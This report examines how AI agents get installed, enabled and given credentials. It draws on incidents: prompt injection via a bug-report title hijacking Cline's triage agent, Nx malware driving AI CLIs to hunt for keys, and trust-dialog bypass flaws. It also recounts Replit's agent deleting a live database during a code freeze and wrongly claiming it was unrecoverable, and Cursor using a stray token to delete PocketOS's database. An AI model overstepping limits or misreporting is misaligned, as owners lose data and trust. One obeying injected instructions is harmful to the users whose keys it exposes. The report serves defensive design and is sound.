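On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the main program was identical to the previous release. The only substantive change was an install script that fetched the latest version of OpenClaw, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. By then, users had downloaded the compromised version roughly 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack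 Detected* (Likhith, 2026).

The theft of the token began with a different agent, Claude, which Cline had set up in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. The agent could run commands, and any GitHub user could start it by filing a report. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. That code could reach the publishing tokens by planting files in a cache that Cline's release process also used. Khan told Cline on 1 January, but the company didn't act until he published the flaw on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working.

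OSV's public advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident as low severity. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, agrees, describing the attack as having "more the character of a prank". OpenClaw is not malicious, and the script did not install or start its Gateway, the background service that lets it keep working between sessions. Plate saw no need for affected users to replace their passwords or keys.

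Likhith considers OpenClaw a dangerous payload that gives an attacker a "persistent foothold". It can run commands and read keys, and its Gateway restarts after a reboot and keeps running if the user removes Cline. But most of this describes OpenClaw after someone has set it up. Likhith writes as if the Gateway installs itself, which Plate's analysis of the package contradicts.

Plate is therefore right that the harm on those machines in February was low, but only because of what the intruder chose to do. No safeguard limited it. The script already had the user's authority, so one more line could have started the Gateway or copied the user's keys. Updating Cline didn't remove OpenClaw; removing it took a separate command. An owner who missed the advisory would still have an agent they didn't know about, probably still at its February version. Likhith notes that earlier versions had a flaw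 that let an attacker take full control through the Gateway. If researchers find another flaw, nobody is likely to update a forgotten copy.

### The Nx compromise

An idle agent can also be useful to malware that arrives later. In August 2025, attackers published compromised versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software projects. Their install script checked for installed AI command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It ran the ones it found with permission prompts turned off and instructed them to search for files that might contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script also collected credentials by conventional means, so the attack didn't depend on the agents.

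The tools were idle until then, but they were more than installed. Many of their owners had signed them in to a model provider, and the tools could read whatever their owners could. A new copy of OpenClaw with no model account would have been much less useful to the attackers unless they supplied a key.

The Nx case also shows why it is difficult to treat "installed" as a separate state. An agent counts as enabled if another program may start it, and on an ordinary laptop almost any program can start a command-line tool that belongs to the same user. Unless something prevents this, the agent is enabled as soon as it is installed. A developer's laptop normally has no equivalent of Android's stopped state for command-line tools. The agent itself could refuse to run until a person had completed a setup step, but malware with the user's full authority might be able to fake that step, so this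 would make misuse harder without reliably preventing it.

### What the installed state should permit

An agent that is only installed should have no background service, and installing it should not run code that the user hasn't approved. The package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm, has blocked dependencies' install scripts by default since version 10, released in January 2025. A default like this would have stopped the scripts in both the Cline and Nx attacks, though not malicious code that runs when the user first opens the program. But some packages need install scripts for legitimate reasons, such as compiling code for a particular machine, and don't work properly until the user approves them. Users who have to approve many scripts may also stop reading them.

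A waiting period would have worked against Cline 2.3.0 too. StepSecurity, the company that published Likhith's analysis, sells a check that by default holds back any npm package version less than two days old. The compromised release was live for eight hours. The check would also delay an urgent security fix, so a company using it needs a way to make exceptions.

Installing an agent should also leave other programs unchanged. Hanff proposes that Claude Desktop register with a browser only after the user has chosen to install the extension there. That would prevent the app from approving extensions or registering with browsers that aren't present. Hanff would also add a prompt the first time the extension connects to the desktop app. The prompt seems unnecessary for someone who has just turned the feature on, but it would help an employee whose company had installed the extension for them.

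Organisations can restrict native messaging themselves, without waiting for vendors to change their installers. Under Microsoft's recommended security settings, as text/plain described them in 2020, Edge ignores native messaging programs registered for a single user, the kind Hanff found. It accepts only programs registered for the whole machine, and registering one that way on Windows requires administrator rights. For Chrome, Tenable's *2.5.1 Ensure 'Configure native messaging blocklist' is set to 'Enabled'* recommends blocking every such program by default and approving them individually. It warns that an extension cut off from its program can behave strangely and generate calls to the helpdesk. This could happen with password managers such as 1Password, which use native messaging, if a company applied the rule without approving their programs first.

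An installed agent should also appear in an inventory. Hanff found the manifest by accident and reported that no screen in macOS, the browsers or Claude Desktop listed such registrations. Hanff wants the app's settings to show each one and let the user revoke it permanently. That would work for Claude Desktop, but not for OpenClaw on a Cline user's machine, because the owner would have no reason to open OpenClaw's settings. An inventory kept by the operating system or the employer could cover both. It should record what installed each agent, because a developer might dismiss an entry for OpenClaw as an old experiment but would have reason to investigate if it showed that Cline's install script had added it.

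For a single user, these rules mean answering an extra question or two and perhaps restarting the browser. They are harder on an administrator who wants the app, the extension and the link between them to work on a new employee's first morning. The administrator could still set up all three together, as long as approving the app didn't automatically approve the other two.

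## Enabled: who switches an agent on, and for what

Someone has to decide to enable an agent, and the scope of that decision is the users, projects, tools and schedules it covers. The decision also applies to a particular version of the agent, with the code, instructions and tools it had at the time. When the office manager set the bookkeeping assistant to start on new invoices, the scope was one shared folder and the version was the release downloaded the day before. If the record shows only that the manager agreed, no one can tell from it later whether the agreement covers what is about to run.

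### Trust prompts, tool servers and administrator switches

A coding agent usually asks whether the user trusts a project before working in it, because a project can contain settings that change what the agent does. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code asks this when a user starts it in a new folder. It saves a yes for later sessions, except in the user's home directory, where the yes lasts for one session.

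Tool servers may need a further decision. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and a tool server is a program that offers tools through it. Some servers run on the user's machine, so approving one also lets the agent launch a program there. By default, a server that a user adds to Claude Code is private to them and works in one project. They can extend it to all their projects or put it in a file shared by everyone working on the project. According to Anthropic's guide to MCP, Claude Code normally prompts each user for approval before using a server from the shared file.

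Administrators can decide what is enabled for a whole organisation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, supports hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, an administrator can turn hooks off for everyone or allow only the ones the organisation supplies. Users can't disable the organisation's hooks from the hook menu.

### Schedules and event triggers

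An owner who sets a schedule or an event trigger decides in advance to start the agent, and may be asleep when it starts. Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks can start at a set time, when another program sends a request, or when something happens in a GitHub repository. Whatever a task does through its owner's accounts appears under the owner's name.

According to Anthropic's guide to these tasks, the owner's stored prompt tells Claude what to do but can't count as approval for particular actions during the run. The default access is much less restrictive. A new task includes every connector on the owner's account (links to outside services such as Slack), and Claude can use them to write as well as read. Someone who wants a nightly summary of bug reports has to remove the connectors that the summary doesn't need.

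A schedule can also go live as a side effect of another decision. On Alludium, a platform for building agents and sharing them with colleagues, an agent is either in development or deployed. Alludium's *Agent Lifecycle* states that no agent becomes deployed "without explicit action", but any schedule that is active during development carries over and is live as soon as the agent is deployed. If the office manager had tested the bookkeeping assistant there with a nightly schedule, clicking "Deploy" would have kept that schedule running in live use.

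When a builder shares an agent on Alludium, its shared schedules are on by default for every colleague who receives it. Colleagues can turn a schedule off for themselves, but the builder can later change the settings for all of them. Alludium advises builders to turn off development schedules before deploying, and to add schedules only after the agent has worked well when run manually. Alludium could build this advice into the platform by leaving each schedule off until someone turns it on.

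### Code that ran before the user answered

Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 had a flaw that let a project run code before the user had agreed to anything. The user only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, CVE, lists it as CVE-2025-59536, *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025). When the entry appeared on 3 October 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

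Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe in *Caught in the Hook* how they found this flaw and two related ones.

| What a project's settings could do | When it took effect | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run hooks with no separate question | After the user trusted the folder | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Approve the project's own tool servers (CVE-2025-59536) | Before the user answered | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
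| Redirect Claude Code's requests, which contained the user's API key | Before the user answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

In the researchers' harmless test of the tool-server flaw, a calculator opened before the user had answered the trust dialog, so the project had in effect approved itself. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a project's tool servers can't run until the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain. It fixed the API key flaw by holding back all requests to its own service until the user has answered the dialog.

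Codex has a stricter rule for settings like the one behind the API key flaw. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists settings that Codex ignores when they come from a project, including the address it sends model requests to. Only the user's own configuration can change them.

The order is easy to get wrong because an agent starts other programs while getting ready, and those programs may read the project's files. In another Claude Code flaw, plugins for the package manager Yarn could run before the user accepted the dialog (MITRE, 2025).

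The hooks flaw was different because the user had already answered the dialog. That dialog said Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected to be asked again before a hook ran, but they were not. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, which helps people understand what they are accepting, but they still have to accept a great deal at once.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) recommends treating trust in a project as equivalent to running its setup script. Hooks, tool servers, editor tasks and environment settings can all run code before the user types anything, and a reviewer would have to find every one. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI could all start a project's tool servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. In all four, the trust dialog defaulted to accepting.

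Attackers already exploit this kind of trust. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open and trust malicious projects in the editor Visual Studio Code. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* notes that developers who decline the prompt can't use the tools at all. A restricted mode, in which the agent could read a project's files but not run anything from them, would make it easier to decline the prompt.

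### Runs with nobody to ask

Many organisations run coding agents on servers that build and test software automatically, with nobody there to answer a dialog. According to an August 2026 version of Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code turns off trust verification in these non-interactive runs. It also loads a project's shared tool servers without asking, unless someone has blocked them. Adversa AI warns that a stranger's proposed change to a project could therefore start a program with no human involved.

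In such a case, whoever set up the automatic run made the decision, perhaps without realising it. Cline's bug-sorting agent had a similar problem, because anyone who could file a bug report could start it.

Codex has a safer default, which is to skip any hook that nobody has reviewed unless whoever starts the run adds an option with "dangerously" in its name. Google also changed how Gemini CLI handles trust in non-interactive environments after researchers found a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

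### Tools that changed after approval

Cursor, an AI code editor, asked for users' approval before it first ran a project's tool server. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-54136, describes a flaw in versions up to 1.2.4. After a user had approved a harmless server, someone else could replace its command with a malicious one, and Cursor would run the new command without a warning. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or a way to write files on the user's machine, so an attack was more likely to come from a colleague's compromised account than from a stranger.

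Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, traced the flaw to how Cursor recorded approvals. Cursor stored the server's name but didn't check whether the command behind that name had changed. They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Their tests showed that any change to the configuration, even an extra space, now triggers a new approval prompt.

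Codex ties its approval of hooks to a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the hook's definition. If *d* is the definition that the user approved and *d*′ is the current one, the hook can run only if:

hash(*d*′) = hash(*d*)

Any edit to a hook's definition changes its hash, and Codex then skips the hook until the user reviews it again. Enabling a plugin doesn't approve the hooks inside it.

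Datadog found that the hash covers the definition but not the scripts it refers to, so a script can change while the approval stays valid. To close this gap, the hash would have to cover those scripts and any other files they run. Datadog also found that the extra review applied only to hooks. Codex started a project's tool servers once the user trusted the project, without a second approval.

Hashing local files can't detect changes to a remote tool server, because its operator can change it without touching anything on the user's machine. A server can change its list of tools while connected, and Claude Code then fetches the new list automatically. An agent could compare the old and new lists and ask the user about any new tool, but this wouldn't reveal a change in what an existing tool does.

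Folder trust can go out of date more slowly. Immersive Labs describes a developer who trusts the folder of their own open-source project. Months later, strangers are proposing changes to the project, and the developer reviews them with an agent that still has the original approval. Asking the developer to renew that approval after every change would be too disruptive in a busy project, but the agent could ask only when a change affects files that can make it start a program.

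### Updates that add new abilities

In July 2026, a Reddit user complained that an update had given ChatGPT's Mac app access to local files without permission (Sohail, 2026, *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List*). The user had asked ChatGPT where some missing projects were, and the answer included an exact folder path on the Mac. The user concluded that the app had bypassed the Mac's privacy settings and was indexing files.

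Other Reddit users disagreed. One explained that any Mac app outside a sandbox can see ordinary folder paths. Another thought OpenAI had replaced the old app with a version that runs commands on the computer, which would explain how it could list files. Sohail's report is based on these posts and includes no statement from OpenAI, so it's weak evidence that the app broke any macOS rule.

Even if the explanation about commands is right, there was still a problem with consent. Someone who had installed a program for chatting now had an agent that could act on their computer. The macOS privacy prompts wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because listing files in an unprotected folder doesn't require a new permission. OpenAI could have kept command-running off after the update until the user turned it on. It's unclear from the complaint whether OpenAI asked users first.

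Cloud agents can change without the user installing an update. In May 2026, Anthropic said its scheduled tasks, then called routines, ran without approval prompts. If another program sent text when it started a routine, Claude received that text as though the user had written it. Unless the owner changed a setting, Claude could push code only to branches (separate lines of work in a project) whose names began with "claude/".

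By November, a second model normally checked actions during a run, and some actions could make the run stop and wait for the owner. Text from other programs now reached Claude with a label marking it as untrusted. These changes made the tasks safer, but the rule on branches had become looser. Claude still used "claude/" branches unless the prompt directed it elsewhere, and an owner who wanted a firm limit had to set it up on GitHub. If the new rules applied to tasks created in May, a task could have gained more freedom over branches without its owner deciding to allow it.

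### What the Firefox figures show

Defaults matter because many people never change them. After a backlash against its plans for AI in Firefox, Mozilla added controls that let users turn off some or all of the browser's AI features. Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that about 1% of users turned AI off completely in the following months, and 3% turned off particular features.

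These figures show that few people used the controls, but not that everyone else had agreed to the features. Suppose *a* is the share of users who knew about the main switch and would take the trouble to use it if they wanted AI off, and *w* is the share of that group who did want it off. Then:

share who turn AI off = *a* × *w*

The 1% figure is consistent with everyone knowing about the switch and only 1% wanting to use it (1 × 0.01), or with only 2% knowing about it and half of them wanting AI off (0.02 × 0.5). Enzor-DeMeo doesn't report how many people saw the controls, and the figures wouldn't include anyone who disliked the features enough to stop using Firefox.

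Enzor-DeMeo also warns against reading the usage figures as enthusiasm, citing a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. He concludes that people value being able to opt out. That may be true, but the usage figures can't show it because they don't measure how the other users felt about the switch.

The differences between features are more informative. Most people found value in translation, for example, and were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI. This suggests a single question about "AI" is too broad to capture what people want. The same probably applies to agents, although translating a page is much less risky than acting in someone's accounts. Mozilla could learn more about consent by asking a random sample of new users to choose, with neither answer preselected, and comparing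 their choices with those of users who got the current default.

### An entry condition for the enabled state

An agent should be enabled only by an explicit decision from someone entitled to make it. Installing the agent or opening a project shouldn't count. Nothing in a project can count as approval of it, and nothing from it should run until the person has answered. The product should record who decided and which scope and version they approved. It should ask again if the scope grows or a new version can do more.

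Let *S* be the approved scope and *P*(*v*) the set of things that the approved version *v* can do. A later run with scope *S*′ and version *v*′ needs no new decision if:

*S*′ ⊆ *S* and *P*(*v*′) ⊆ *P*(*v*)

An update that corrects a rounding error in the bookkeeping assistant satisfies both conditions, so the assistant can keep running. If an update lets it send payment reminders, the manager has to approve the new ability. If a colleague wants to add the payroll folder as a trigger, someone has to approve the larger scope. Nobody needs to approve a change that only removes a folder or a tool. In an unattended run, the agent would rely on the approvals already on record and skip anything they don't cover.

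Nobody can list everything an agent might do. Cursor and Codex avoid this problem by checking whether the approved text has changed, but they also request approval again for harmless edits. Browsers check whether an extension's list of permissions has grown, so they request approval less often but can miss a new use of an old permission. The stricter text check makes sense for tool settings that come with a project, since a small edit can start a completely different program. Comparing permission lists is more practical for a vendor's own updates, as long as the lists include abilities such as running commands, which an operating system may not treat as a separate permission.

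People may click through these questions too, as studies of approval fatigue would suggest. But this rule produces far fewer questions than approving each action, because people are asked only when the agent's scope or abilities grow, not every time it runs. A task that runs every night for a year and gains new tools twice would need three decisions for 365 runs. Each later question could show only what had changed, and neither answer should be selected in advance. Prompting people about an added space makes them more likely to click through, because they learn that the question is usually pointless.

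Even a well-designed question won't protect a developer who trusts a malicious project out of habit. Datadog therefore recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, where malicious code would have much less to steal.

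## Credentialed: when an agent gains authority over other systems

An agent needs credentials to empty a bank account or delete a company's live database, but it often gets them without anyone deciding that it should.

### Four ways to get authority

When an agent inherits its user's login, starting the agent is enough to credential it. Coding agents on laptops and agents in signed-in browsers usually work this way.

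An agent may instead receive a token that someone creates or approves for it. The office manager did this by pasting in the bank key. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve an app's access to an account without giving the app a password. The service lists the access the app requests and issues a token if the user agrees.

Some organisations give an agent its own identity, much like a staff account, with a separate name, permissions and log entries. The agent has none of its user's access unless an administrator grants it.

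An agent may also find a credential that someone left accessible, such as a key in an old configuration file. Nobody granted the agent that authority, but a service that accepts the key can't distinguish the agent from an authorized user.

### Scope, lifetime, audience and delegation

A credential's *scope* is the set of operations and resources it covers, and its *lifetime* is how long it works. Its *audience* is the service that should accept it, so a payroll system should reject a token issued for the invoice database. *Delegation* means passing authority from one party to another, ideally with a record of whose authority the agent is using.

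*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of a token whose scope far exceeds the task. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of token and asks for a summary of the open issues in one project. The task needs two read-only tools, but the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can access.

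Suppose the building firm keeps its accounts in a database of 40 tables, and a token can allow reading, changing or deleting each one. One token allows all of this for a year. Another allows only reading the invoices table, for fifteen minutes. A crude measure of exposure multiplies tables by operations by minutes:

40 × 3 × 525,600 = 63,072,000

1 × 1 × 15 = 15

By this measure the year-long token carries about 4.2 million times as much exposure. The expected harm doesn't differ by that factor, because a program can copy or delete a table in seconds. The advantage of the smaller token depends on what goes wrong:

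| What goes wrong | Year-long, full-access token | Fifteen-minute, single-table token |
|---|---|---|
| A thief finds a copy three weeks later | The thief can read, change or delete everything | The token has expired |
| The agent tries to delete the payroll table | The deletion succeeds | The database refuses |
| An email tricks the agent into looking for salaries | The agent can read them | The database refuses |
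| An email tricks the agent into copying invoices | The agent can read them | The agent can read them |

A short credential lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it doesn't protect against mistakes during the task. The protection is much weaker if the agent holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new short-lived ones.

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, the service should allow an operation only if the user may perform it and someone has granted it to the agent. If *U* is the set of operations open to the user and *G* is the set granted to the agent, the agent's authority is:

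*U* ∩ *G*

An agent that inherits the user's login has all of *U*, and the service may not be able to tell the agent from the user. The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens calls this impersonation, and contrasts it with delegation, in which the token can identify both the user and the program acting for them. If the bookkeeping assistant pays the wrong supplier, a log based on delegation can show that the assistant made the payment on the manager's behalf.

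*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility as well as authority. It argues that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. On this view, an access token that can delete a table may deserve more caution than one that can only save drafts, even if the first expires in fifteen minutes and the second lasts a year.

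### Agent identities and logged-out browsing

Microsoft Entra manages logins and permissions for organisations, and its Agent ID service extends this to agents. A developer creates a blueprint for a type of agent, then uses it to create an identity for each agent. The blueprint holds the secret or certificate, and the identities get their tokens through it instead of having their own passwords. Microsoft also has organisations name a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent. An agent can act with its own permissions or on behalf of a signed-in user.

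A separate identity stops an agent from automatically receiving all of its user's permissions, but someone still has to choose which permissions the agent gets. An agent with its own identity and permanent access to every database is hardly safer than one with a shared key, although it is easier to trace. The blueprint's secret also needs careful protection, because anyone who stole it could act as any agent created from that blueprint.

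People using an AI browser at home can get some of the same protection by keeping the agent signed out. OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in October 2025 with a logged-out mode for ChatGPT's agent, in which the agent doesn't use the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites. The agent then has only an ordinary visitor's access to those sites, so it could compare timber prices for the building firm but couldn't open the firm's mailbox or order on its account. If a task needs an account, the user can sign in to that one site.

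Logged-out browsing is an example of the combination 1101, an agent that executes without credentials. A malicious page could still trick the agent into entering information from the user's request in a form. Logged-out browsing also protects only people who choose it, unless the browser makes it the default.

### Replit: one database for testing and live use

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the app's live production database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should make no changes. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo, but the deleted data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

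Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, so an agent that could test a change could also delete live data. Replit had made this choice for its users. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction and did not change the agent's access.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the databases automatically. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database, and the published app uses a separate one. The agent can still delete test data, but that is much less serious.

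### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had used OAuth to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to export data from these Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence group, which reported the campaign, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

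The attackers searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other services. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. Customers had pasted sensitive details into support requests, so permission to read those requests could give access to other systems.

Each customer's administrators had approved the connection, and Salesloft, Drift's owner, had decided what access to request. A website chat agent needs to look up a contact or record a new enquiry, but these tokens also let anyone who held them export support records in bulk. They could do this without tricking the agent, even when it wasn't running.

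### AWS: an engineer's permissions and the Kiro agent

In December 2025, an interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected Cost Explorer in one of two regions in mainland China. Cost Explorer helps customers track their spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a later *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

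Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. In its statement, it blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It described the event as extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

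The overly broad role belonged to the engineer, who had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon's comments in The Decoder. Amazon hasn't said who configured it. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. Whoever misconfigured the role therefore also widened Kiro's access, perhaps without thinking about Kiro.

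Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The role determined what Kiro could delete, but the decision to delete may still have been Kiro's mistake. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which addresses the permissions problem for both people and agents.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database.

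Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post written before the data had been recovered. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It looked for another token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

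Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says the company didn't know that it could also delete databases, and complains that Railway's tokens had no narrower scopes. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, contradicts that complaint. Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and a project token could cover just one environment. But Abdelwahab admits that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token for the entire account.

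Crane still has a point about operations, because Railway's list of tokens doesn't include one that can change domains but not delete data. A project token that covered production might have allowed the same deletion. PocketOS decided to create and store the token, and Railway decided what kind of token the easiest route would produce, but nobody decided to give it to Cursor.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the company also changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. This safeguard works even if an agent has a token it should never have found.

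### Why this step changes the possible harm most

Installing an agent adds software to a machine, and enabling it makes it more likely to run. Credentials determine how much anyone can lose when it runs. Cursor had found the Railway token, so its mistake left car rental companies without their recent bookings on a Saturday morning. Without the token, the command would have failed.

Credentials can also cause harm when the agent isn't running, as the Drift thefts show, and the people harmed often never chose to use the agent.

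This increase in possible harm sometimes comes when the agent is enabled. Someone who enables an agent that inherits their login may not notice that they are also making the larger decision to give it their access to other systems.

### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

Broad permissions would be less worrying if agents reliably used only the ones they needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three of the tools carried more authority than necessary. One task was to change an employee's manager in a company's records. The model could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks.

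The researchers made the first call to each of the three ordinary tools fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The model had five turns and could retry a tool, try another or stop. If *p*(*t*) is the privilege of tool *t*, using a tool *h* counted as over-privileged if:

*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*) for some suitable tool *l* that the model had not yet tried

Six of the eleven models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tool failures had a large effect on these choices. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool in 53 scenarios, but it went straight to one in only five of them. In 35, it first tried two ordinary tools.

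The 30% figure therefore mainly reflects what agents do when something goes wrong, as it did at PocketOS. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models and also ran three of them without failures. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures and made an over-privileged choice in 56.6% of scenarios with them.

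Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two models, and both became much less willing to carry out harmful tasks, but the over-privileged rate only fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. This makes sense because a request such as changing an employee's manager is harmless, and the risk comes from how the agent carries it out. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

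Parkinson and colleagues tried a cheaper measure. They added a label to each tool's description with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools at the same level before moving up. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model they tested:

| What the researchers added | Over-privileged choice | Powerful tool used at any point | Task finished without a powerful tool |
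|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate of over-privileged choices but hardly changed how often the model eventually used a powerful tool. The standard measure excludes choices made after the model has tried each ordinary tool, even though any of them would have worked on a second attempt. With labels alone, the model often tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one.

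An agent that rarely uses powerful tools can also complete fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used one, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks without extra help because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Stopping makes sense when the alternative is deleting a database, but it is annoying when the network was only down for a second.

These were simulations with deliberately unreliable tools, and newer models may behave differently. But even with both measures in place, Qwen3.5-397B used unnecessary authority in about two in five scenarios. A limit the model can't override is safer than relying on the model to choose its tools well.

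### Permissions that follow the task

Companies usually assign permissions by role because nobody has time to work out what an employee needs for every task. An agent's task often arrives as text, so software can try to work out which permissions the task needs before the agent starts.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) built and tested a system that limits an AI agent's permissions to those its task needs. The system starts with the maximum permissions allowed for the user's department. A small language model then reads the task and predicts which of fifteen permissions it needs. Finally, fixed rules remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending data to outside websites, except where company policy allows them.

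Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all fifteen scores 31. Limiting permissions by department cut this score by 27.9% on average, and adding the task predictions raised the average reduction to 84.4%. The fixed rules removed nothing further on these tasks because the model's predictions never contained a combination that the rules prohibited.

The 84.4% figure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that removed everything would score 100%. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10%, and no version met both that standard and the one for precision. If the building firm used such a system, the bookkeeping assistant might have to ask for more access, or fail, on roughly one invoice in four.

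The tests used 100 non-malicious tasks from an invented company. An attacker who can influence the task description might persuade the model to predict more permissions than necessary. The model should therefore predict permissions from the manager's request, before the assistant opens any invoice or email. Prediction also could not fix permissions that were too broad, such as "read the database", which covered both harmless and highly sensitive records.

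Permissions may also need to change during a task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent normally holds a small baseline of authority and borrows more for a limited time. The agent's owner sets an outer limit on what it can borrow. A separate program issues the credentials and charges the agent for holding them, using a budget that refills slowly. The charge per minute is:

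*s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

Here *w* is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration). The factor *h* increases when the agent makes repeated requests, and *s* increases as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions.

In an illustrative simulation, an agent fixes a failed software build. It holds read access for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute, then read and write access for six minutes at 14 units per minute, using 93 units in total. Requesting both from the start for twenty minutes would have used 240. The example illustrates the idea of adding access only when it is needed, but it doesn't show that real agents would save their budget.

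The budget also gives weaker protection than a fixed rule. In a second example, a malicious message tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget lets the agent get read access to eight private projects but not a ninth. The fixed rule stops the agent from publishing the code by forbidding any session to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The rule still applies after the agent gives up its access to the private code, because the agent may remember what it read.

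The bookkeeping assistant's job would break this rule, because it reads invoices from strangers, sees the firm's financial records and prepares payments. The firm would have to split the work between separate agents or approve an exception. The scheme also depends on every credential coming from the program that issues them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that credentials that reach the agent by another route weaken the scheme's guarantees, and the Railway token in PocketOS's files would have bypassed it.

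### Permissions that are dangerous together

Several agents can be dangerous together even if each has sensible permissions. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant can write notes about invoices but can't release payments, while a second agent reads those notes and releases payments that look correct. Anyone who tricks the assistant into writing a false note may be able to move money through the second agent.

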